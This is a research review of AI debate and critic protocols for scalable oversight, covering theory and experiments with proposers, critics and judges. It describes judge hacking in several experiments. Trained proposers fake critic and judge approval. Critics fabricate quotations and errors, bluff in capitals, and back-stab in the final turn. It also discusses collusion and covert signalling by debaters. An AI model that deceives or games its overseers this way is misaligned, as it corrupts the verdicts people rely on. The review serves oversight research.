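The estimator earns its reward by giving estimates that agree from one round to the next and finally with the human. Its errors don't lower its average reward unless the proposer can predict their direction.

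Suppose the estimator knows that one of the 1,024 steps is false but not which. When the proposer splits the argument into halves, the estimator gives each half a 1/2 probability of being correct. A quarter of the argument gets 3/4, and a single step eventually gets 1,023/1,024. These estimates are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing on average before the last round. In that round, it can say "too low" and gain 1/1,024 if the step is true. Once in 1,024 debates, the step is false and the proposer loses 1,023/1,024. The gains and losses cancel, so the dishonest argument earns nothing on average.

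The same estimates are a problem for an honest proposer whose 1,024 steps are all true. It gains 1/1,024 in the last round of every debate, barely more than the liar gets, so distinguishing the two in training would take a very large number of debates. The argument is fragile because a doubt too small to notice at any one step can overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Errors would have to affect a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

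The main theorem shows that if an honest proposer can answer every subquestion and its argument is stable, it receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. It also shows that for every proposer strategy, whether or not the argument is stable, some estimator limits the average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. An unstable argument will lose even if it is correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

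The second part shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training may not find it. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, and the paper says that this procedure "cannot be run". The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and the estimator has to adapt to the particular proposer it faces. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.

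### Limiting how much one mistake can matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler critic. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic wins immediately if it shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the bottom level, the judge checks the proposer's answer.

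Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim. If the proposer had named only 50 papers, the critic would win by pointing out that a single mistake would overturn the claim.

Li and colleagues prove that an honest proposer always wins if the claim is true, it can answer every subclaim, and it can keep the sensitivity at each level below ρ, the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate. If the claim is false, the proposer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, whatever it does. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, this minimum is 1 in 64. The full argument would have 970,299 parts at the bottom level, but about 290 debates would catch a false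 answer with 99 per cent probability. These guarantees hold for every individual question, and each side's honest strategy is best whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgement is the only way to learn whether a basic step is true. Halving a chain of 1,024 steps gives ρ = 2 and d = 10, so ρ^d is again 1,024. A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time would need at least 1,004 judgements. Changing the rules of debate therefore won't help a critic that can't tell true steps from false ones. The proposer has to supply a less fragile argument, or someone has to find another way to check the steps. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the proposer provide enough tests to be convincing together, even if no single test is. For mathematics, they suggest proofs that a computer can verify.

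The critic in this protocol has to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Once the rule for combining subclaims is precise, an ordinary program could make the random choice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, its protocols work when a small share of wrong judgements can't change the result, or when the judgements have a special algebraic structure. Opposed payoffs may add little where random checks are enough.

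### True answers with a hidden slant

Even if the true answer wins, a debater has some control over what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues consider a proposer that tries to win while also conveying information about an unrelated matter. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the judge accepts any stated probability that is close enough to the right one, so the proposer can go slightly higher to signal one thing or slightly lower to signal another, and still win. Each signal carries little information, but they show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A coding agent might do something similar by choosing, from many true arguments for a change, those that make a particular supplier look good.

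As a partial remedy, they have the critic also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This makes more work for the judge and leaves less room for this kind of signalling, but it doesn't rule out other kinds.

Rules that don't allow rebuttal can fail altogether. In Sornwanee's game, whether all the agents lie depends on whether their number is even or odd. The agents may present evidence only for their own answers, so when the evidence on both sides is nearly equal in strength, the side with more agents wins. The theorems also assume that the human ignores the fact that an advocate selected the evidence, and that the debate lasts long enough to outweigh the human's initial opinion. Irving and colleagues' rules further favor the truth because a single agent can defeat a false claim by exposing a flaw in it.

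### Assumptions that today's models break

No real model has unlimited computing power, and the human debates on physics questions suggest that this limit matters in practice. Trained models don't play optimally either. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned to quibble over correct solutions.

The proofs also need a judge whose answer to a basic question doesn't depend on how persuasively a debater argues. Some allow the judge's answers to vary at random, but none of them covers a judge that can be swayed by clever wording. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) found such a judge in an experiment where prompted models debated how the parts of a text's argument relate. Debating every case changed 249 of the system's initial answers for the better and 236 for the worse. Debate helped when the model that gave the initial answer had been unsure. When it had been very confident,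 62 per cent of the 49 changes were for the worse, because a debater misled the judge with a plausible counterargument. Training can make this worse by teaching debaters to exploit the judge.

The prover-estimator protocol and Li and colleagues' protocol also require an honest proposer to answer every subquestion that might come up. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to give a step-by-step argument that a layperson could check, because their confidence rests on experience. Language models also learn by generalising from data, so they can probably answer many questions correctly without being able to give such an argument. A model might then give the right answer and still lose the debate.

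## Adding a critic without further training

The easiest way to set up opposed agents is to prompt existing models for an answer, a critique and a verdict. Without training, the only payoffs are those described in the prompts, and models often ignore them. Such a critic probably helps more by checking the answer a second time than by having an incentive to win.

The builder first has to decide whether the critic must object or may agree. A critic that must object will also object to correct answers, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to go by the quality of the objection. If the critic may agree, the judge also learns the critic's verdict, but the critic can approve every answer without checking it.

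Speaking order matters too, because judges may favour whoever speaks second. To avoid this, Carro, Mester and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time and showed every debate in both orders (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). The builder must also choose whether to allow rebuttals and whether the judge sees all the evidence the debaters see.

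### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested this design on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. According to the programming prompt, the critic would lose if it disagreed with a correct answer, so its stated incentive was to be right rather than to beat the proposer. The comparison condition was consultancy.

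Most of the proposed answers were correct, so a judge could have reached a high accuracy by approving nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. For each of the two classes, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and took the average. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all of them is 80 per cent accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A judge that approves 76 of the correct answers and rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect ones is 86 per cent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.75.

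The critic raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the five pairs of models. The table shows the gain over consultancy in points (hundredths), with its 95 per cent confidence interval. It also shows the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge approved. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code.

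| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Wrong answers approved, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
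| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the judges approved fewer wrong answers than before and rejected about as many correct ones. This is useful if the verdicts are later used as training rewards, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it.

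One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the submitted program rejected only totals below n. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again, tried an input neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

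Adding a second confident-sounding consultant instead of a critic did not help the judges. When two consultants each defended their own answer, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did significantly worse.

### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues infer that a critic helps under two conditions. The first is that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as the judge's. In all five pairs, the critic's model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

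The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1, and the critic correctly named 0 as the failing input. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no special case for 0, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

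The evidence for these conditions is thin. The experiment had only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough without the other. The successful pairs also included both of the pairs that worked on puzzles. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour from transcripts, and no human checked its labels. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and say they could have missed gains of up to about three to five points in the unsuccessful pairs.

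The first condition also follows almost arithmetically, because in the successful pairs, judges that saw the critique ended within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. The judge matters more when the critic has a reason to mislead, which these critics did not have.

A better judge can make the critic less useful. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was already playing the critic. Judging from the answer alone, the larger model had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one. Debate stayed at about 0.84 with either judge, and its gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

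The wording of the judge's prompt also affected the comparison. The original prompt warned the judge against the proposer's defence and required the judge to give a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. Some judges invented one. In one debate, both debaters correctly considered the program sound, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the end of a list, although the line above ruled out that case.

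With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved by about eight points and debate by one, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 7.3 points. With both the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. For gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 in every format, partly because the judge produced more malformed verdicts. A prompt that works for one judge may therefore need retesting on another.

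Before adding a critic, a builder can compare its accuracy with the judge's on a small sample of work with known answers. The judge and the critic first classify the same answers separately. If the critic does better, the builder then shows its critiques to the judge and sees whether the judge's verdicts improve and whether the judge still does its own checking.

The known answers have to be right, and even in established benchmarks they can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, largely using language models, and flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range, but its test required nine dates for 1 to 10 January instead of ten. In an earlier experiment on this benchmark, judges of debates approved 90 per cent of the answers that the tests marked as wrong, while judges that saw only the answer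 approved 30 per cent. Elasky and Nakasako traced that difference to faulty tasks and tests rather than to debate itself.

In all five pairs, critics approved wrong answers more often than they objected to correct ones. On the puzzles, they usually approved a wrong answer because they adopted the proposer's rule and checked that the answer followed it, without checking the rule against the examples. Critics wrongly objected to under 2 per cent of all answers on puzzles, but to 3 to 11 per cent on code. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that lowered a counter, so it reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. A critic that can run the program has less need to trace it. Elasky and colleagues recommend asking critics for specific checks, such as a failing input, rather than for general disagreement.

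### What rebuttals add

In the three successful pairs, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges that saw only the answer and this message gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed many more verdicts, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the verdicts were no more accurate overall.

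Stopping after the first critique saves money. For the larger Qwen pair, it cost about 2.1 cents per problem instead of 5.9, and for the Claude pair, 76 cents per puzzle instead of $1.55, not counting the proposer's answer. The result applies to verdicts from untrained models, and rebuttals may still help during training.

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) tested a different arrangement in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* and found a slightly larger benefit from longer exchanges. Each of two answers had its own advocates, a judge scored their arguments, and a jury of five prompted models voted for the better answer. With three advocates per answer and a single round, the verdict matched human preferences in 85.1 per cent of cases on a test of conversational answers. One advocate per answer and several rounds gave 86.3 per cent and used about 50 per cent more tokens. Continuing the debate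 after the scores had settled changed only 6 per cent of verdicts.

Most of that system's advantage seems to have come from having more jurors. One juror without an assigned personality reached 72.5 per cent, the same as an ordinary single judge, while five reached 81.3 per cent. All roles used GPT-4-Turbo, an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Human judges and AI judges

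Two experiments from 2024 help explain why results on debate have differed so much. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not read, and debate helped both human and model judges. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, included tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and there debate helped little or not at all. Quoting a hidden text gives the judge new evidence, but when the judge can already see the material, such as a program, a debater can only direct the judge's attention to part of it.

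Carro and colleagues studied judges who begin with an opinion. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one.

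The human part involved 507 people, recruited online, in five conditions. Those who judged a debate alone were right 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards, a significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy condition, where a single model argued for an assigned statement and the judge could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change.

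These groups were small. The percentages for debate match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. A group that starts below half can improve just by guessing, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The final difference of nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after reading it, but the improvement was not significant after correction. Debate probably did help these people, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

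After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked people about a related statement instead of the one debated, and 58.4 per cent chose correctly, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original statement before the debate. The 58.4 per cent wasn't significantly better than chance, so it is weak evidence that people had corrected a broader belief.

The title's claim about AI models is too broad. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The changes for GPT-4o and two Gemini models were too small to rule out chance.

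Carro and colleagues also told the models to adopt a correct or a false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. This lowered their initial accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, while three other large models showed no significant change. But the prompt asked each model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise the better argument.

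The human and AI results are therefore hard to compare. The uninstructed AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, and most of the large ones were much more accurate before a debate than the humans were after one. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also fit the experiments with hidden texts.

Assigning sides to the debaters may explain some of the difference from Elasky and colleagues' results. In every debate about supersonic aircraft, one copy of Claude had to defend a false statement, so the judge could learn nothing from which side each debater took. Elasky and colleagues' critic could state its own conclusion, which helped the judges in the successful pairs.

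Using several human judges helped when they voted separately. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group decisions, giving more weight to confident judges, and accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards. Letting the human groups discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to discuss the case and reach consensus, falling from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A builder using several judges should probably collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

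### Critics in coding agents

Coding agents often produce work that an evaluator can run, which gives it better evidence than an argument would. An engineer at Anthropic has described a setup, inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and an evaluator build complete applications without human intervention. The evaluator needed written criteria to grade matters of taste, such as whether a design is good. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents that graded their own work consistently overrated mediocre results. The separate evaluator was therefore set up to be sceptical. It operates the running application through a browser-testing tool and sends feedback to the generator. The opposition comes from the agents' roles, since the evaluator is meant to help the generator improve the application.

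*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic to check the evaluator, which can also be wrong. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and the critic looks for false or missing points in the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds. The main agent revises the code only after this exchange, and a new review then begins. If the first review finds no faults and the critic agrees, the process ends. The method has no opposed payoffs and no separate judge, so it tests the value of a second check more than that of opposed incentives.

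Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The main agent alone solved 77 per cent of 105 programming tasks. The rate was the same with one reviewer and 75 per cent with two independent reviewers. With three reviewers whose reports went to a fourth agent, it was 82 per cent in the paper's table of results but 85 per cent in its text. With a reviewer and a critic, it was 87 per cent, or about five more tasks solved than the larger team managed by the table's figure. Qiu and Gill report no significance test for this difference.

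The same method did worst at reviewing code rather than writing it. On 100 real proposals for code changes, a GPT-5.2 judge compared the agents' comments with those of human reviewers. The reviewer-critic pair had an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently rejected it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful objections and added one of its own.

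Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to choose one of three responses: agree; disagree and cite code that contradicts the reviewer; or raise a concern without such evidence. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the bug, so it could no longer settle the disagreement just by sounding confident. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They designed the rule after studying failures on this benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new code. The score also penalises valid comments that the human reviewers did not make.

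In a larger test, agents had to repair 500 real faults in open-source software. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for the main agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. For a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib, the critic corrected the reviewer's mistake about where the problem lay, and the main agent repaired the cause instead of the symptom. For a fault in the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not dismiss the question as irrelevant to the task, and the main agent rewrote more code than necessary and failed the tests. The main agent alone had made a smaller change that passed.

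## Training a proposer and a critic against each other

Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. In their experiment, the outcomes of the debates did not change the proposer. Training, by contrast, aims to improve the proposer by using the judge's verdicts as rewards. The builder can then discard the critic and keep the proposer.

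*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained a model to win debates about texts the judge couldn't read. The training used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of outputs and makes a model more likely to produce the better one. The experiment measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which improved. Earlier training experiments had failed to show this improvement. But the debaters had to defend whichever answer the experimenters assigned to them, and half the time it was wrong, so they couldn't learn to choose better answers.

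### How one training step works

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both proposer and critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stay fixed. Working alone, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. This imitates a company using its previous model to grade its next one.

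A debate runs as follows.

1. The model reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, now with the critic's prompt, reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer receives the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

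The true answers play no part in these rewards. The experimenters used them only to measure what the proposer had learned.

The training procedure needs several attempts at the same turn to determine which responses should get more reward, so it randomly picks one turn to repeat. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. The judge votes on each critique, and only the critiques affect the weights. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and one critique of each, and only the solutions affect the weights. About half of each batch therefore trains each role.

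When one model plays both sides, each turn earns only its own side's reward, so the model gains nothing as critic by going easy on its own proposal. In a separate post on the study, Kenton and colleagues say they start from a model that isn't misaligned enough to collude and try to train it in a way that keeps collusion from developing. They don't claim this would work on a model that is already badly misaligned, since two copies of it could work together to fool the judge.

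The game also needs balancing. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, but set no such limit on the proposer's solution. The limit was in the prompt, and the critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit.

### What the critic changed

On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. A proposer rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, which serves as an approximate ceiling. With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that the critic closed is

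(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45 per cent figure is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. The share would be 57 per cent if the true ceiling were one point lower, and 37 per cent if it were one point higher. The comparison between training with and without a critic uses only four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

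Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as at the start for much longer. A builder who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training. For that builder, keeping accuracy stable matters more than raising the peak by two points.

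One problem shows what the proposer learned when no critic was present. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on top of a pile one at a time, in numerical order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come next. The correct number is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon or might have been typed before lunch. After its calculation, the proposer wrote imaginary comments in which the critic found no flaws and the judge approved every step, then added "Easy win", and the real judge accepted the answer.

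Such impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by the time it was 60 per cent complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer hacked the judge sooner. They suggest that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, so a trick learned on one works on the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

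With a critic, the late-stage proposer did not show these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques worked as intended. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression at a point the variables could not reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution involving the terms of a geometric sequence. The judge checked the objection and sided with the proposer.

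The rewards alone can't show whether the two roles are still learning, because r stays flat if both improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later stages of the same run. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through the run and the proposer at about 40 per cent, which is also when accuracy levelled off. They saw no clear sign of the two sides cycling through strategies, each forgetting how to beat an old one.

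They also tested a judge weakened by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It could hardly solve a problem itself, so it depended more on the debate. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also rebut the critique. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

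### When the critic hacks the judge

Without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They don't explain the collapse in detail, but it may have happened because the critic won almost regardless of what the proposer wrote. Correct and incorrect solutions would then have earned almost the same reward, leaving the proposer little to learn from.

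The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this, since it forces the proposer to be very convincing. They also think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held. Explaining a subtle error in a long program or research plan could easily take more than 150 words, so a limit that keeps the critic from becoming aggressive would also keep it from explaining such an error. The problems tested here may not reveal this drawback.

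Word limits did not keep the critic honest when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic then mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capitals. The weakened judge was easily swayed. When the proposer was given a rebuttal, it answered in the same style. Although this did not improve the debate, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts improved.

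Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic by design. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a side regardless of the facts. After training, they keep only the proposer's first response, so the critic's lies never reach a user. This makes sense if the product is the proposer, but a critic trained this way is unsuitable for deployment as a code reviewer.

Several simpler arrangements failed. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws and, separately, freezing the critic's weights. Both did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, but they give no figures for these runs and don't explain why draws failed. Two variants of training without a critic also did worse than the plain version of it. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up the judge hacking,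 because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

### Opposition by reward and by prompt

Players in this study stopped following their prompts because of the rewards. The "Honest Broker" critic never got a reward for confirming correct solutions, so it learned to stop confirming them.

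Early in training, the proposer told to give wrong answers sometimes revealed its instruction by writing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". It abandoned the instruction after about a fifth of the training, then reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a normally prompted proposer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. Even when both players had misleading prompts and the judge was weak, the proposer's peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

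The misleading critic was prompted to attack correct solutions and defend incorrect ones. Attacking a correct solution can earn reward, and with the weak judge the critic kept inventing errors to the end of training. Defending an incorrect solution reduces the critic's reward. Early in training it sometimes conceded to plainly faulty mathematics, but the later behaviour that Kenton and colleagues describe is all fabricated errors and bluffing. Training seems to have kept only the part of the instruction that earned reward.

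A prompt therefore sets an agent's behaviour at the start of training, but the reward has far more influence on its final behaviour. A safeguard doesn't belong in the critic's prompt if the reward discourages the behaviour it calls for. A builder who wants critics to admit when a solution is right has to reward that admission. This requires a reliable way to recognise correct solutions, which the builder lacked in the first place.

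The judge, by contrast, is not trained, so its instructions keep their effect. But they help only as far as the judge can follow them. Even with a prompt to ignore persuasive language, the weakened judge was swayed by capital letters and invented quotations.

None of this shows that debate training would correct a model that had learned to deceive. Kenton and colleagues call misleading prompts a relatively mild test and leave tests of models with learned misalignment to future work.

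### An experiment in which the judge got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a similar pair, but with worse results for the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both roles on the harder problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. They compared two-turn and four-turn debates, both with the critic speaking last, against two other methods, training on true answers and consultancy.

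The proposer's accuracy rose in all four cases. As the researchers had expected, it ended higher with both debates than with consultancy, but lower than with training on true answers. But after about 50 training steps of the four-turn debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, which Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab".

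The proposer learns from differences in reward between solutions to the same problem, which is why it could improve while its judge got worse. The following table uses invented numbers and assumes that 80 per cent of solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | Extra reward for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer fools the judge** | 99% | 99% | 79% | 0 |
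| **Critic fools the judge** | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |

The first judge is right far more often, but its rewards don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The second is wrong most of the time, but a proposer still gets more reward for being correct. A critic that wins too often therefore harms the proposer only to the extent that it removes this difference in reward, though it always harms anyone who relies on the verdicts.

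Wells and colleagues blame this kind of judge hacking on two features of their game. The critic has no incentive to be honest, and it has the last word. The main version of Kenton and colleagues' game had both features too, yet its judge stayed reliable. The two features may therefore be necessary for the hacking, but they aren't enough to produce it.

Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for the model from the start, so the experimenters had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). There is some evidence that the problems were too easy. In a second set of runs, Wells and colleagues also used the Qwen model as the judge, and it classified solutions almost perfectly at the beginning. In those runs, the advantage of debate over consultancy disappeared.

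But long critiques and weak judges seem to explain the judge hacking better than easy problems, which can't be the main reason. The hacking was slower and milder with the near-perfect Qwen judge than with Llama, and it appeared in Kenton and colleagues' harder setting as soon as the critic could write at length. At up to 768 tokens a turn, Wells and colleagues' critic could write roughly 570 words, nearly four times the longest limit Kenton and colleagues used. And bluffs misled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge even with a word limit in place.

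This explanation doesn't account for why an unrestrained critic made accuracy collapse in one study while accuracy kept rising in the other. Perhaps Wells and colleagues' runs were too short to reach the collapse, since their cost estimate of $250 a run assumes only 100 steps. Or perhaps correct solutions kept enough of an advantage even though their critic won often. They report a single random seed and say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Their consultancy runs never collapsed either, so they couldn't observe whether a critic prevents collapse.

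Wells and colleagues propose two fixes. The critic could lose a lot of reward when the proposer exposes a false objection, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time. The first requires a judge that can tell whether the objection was false. The second would prevent the back-stab but not the emotional language.

### Does the critic need training at all?

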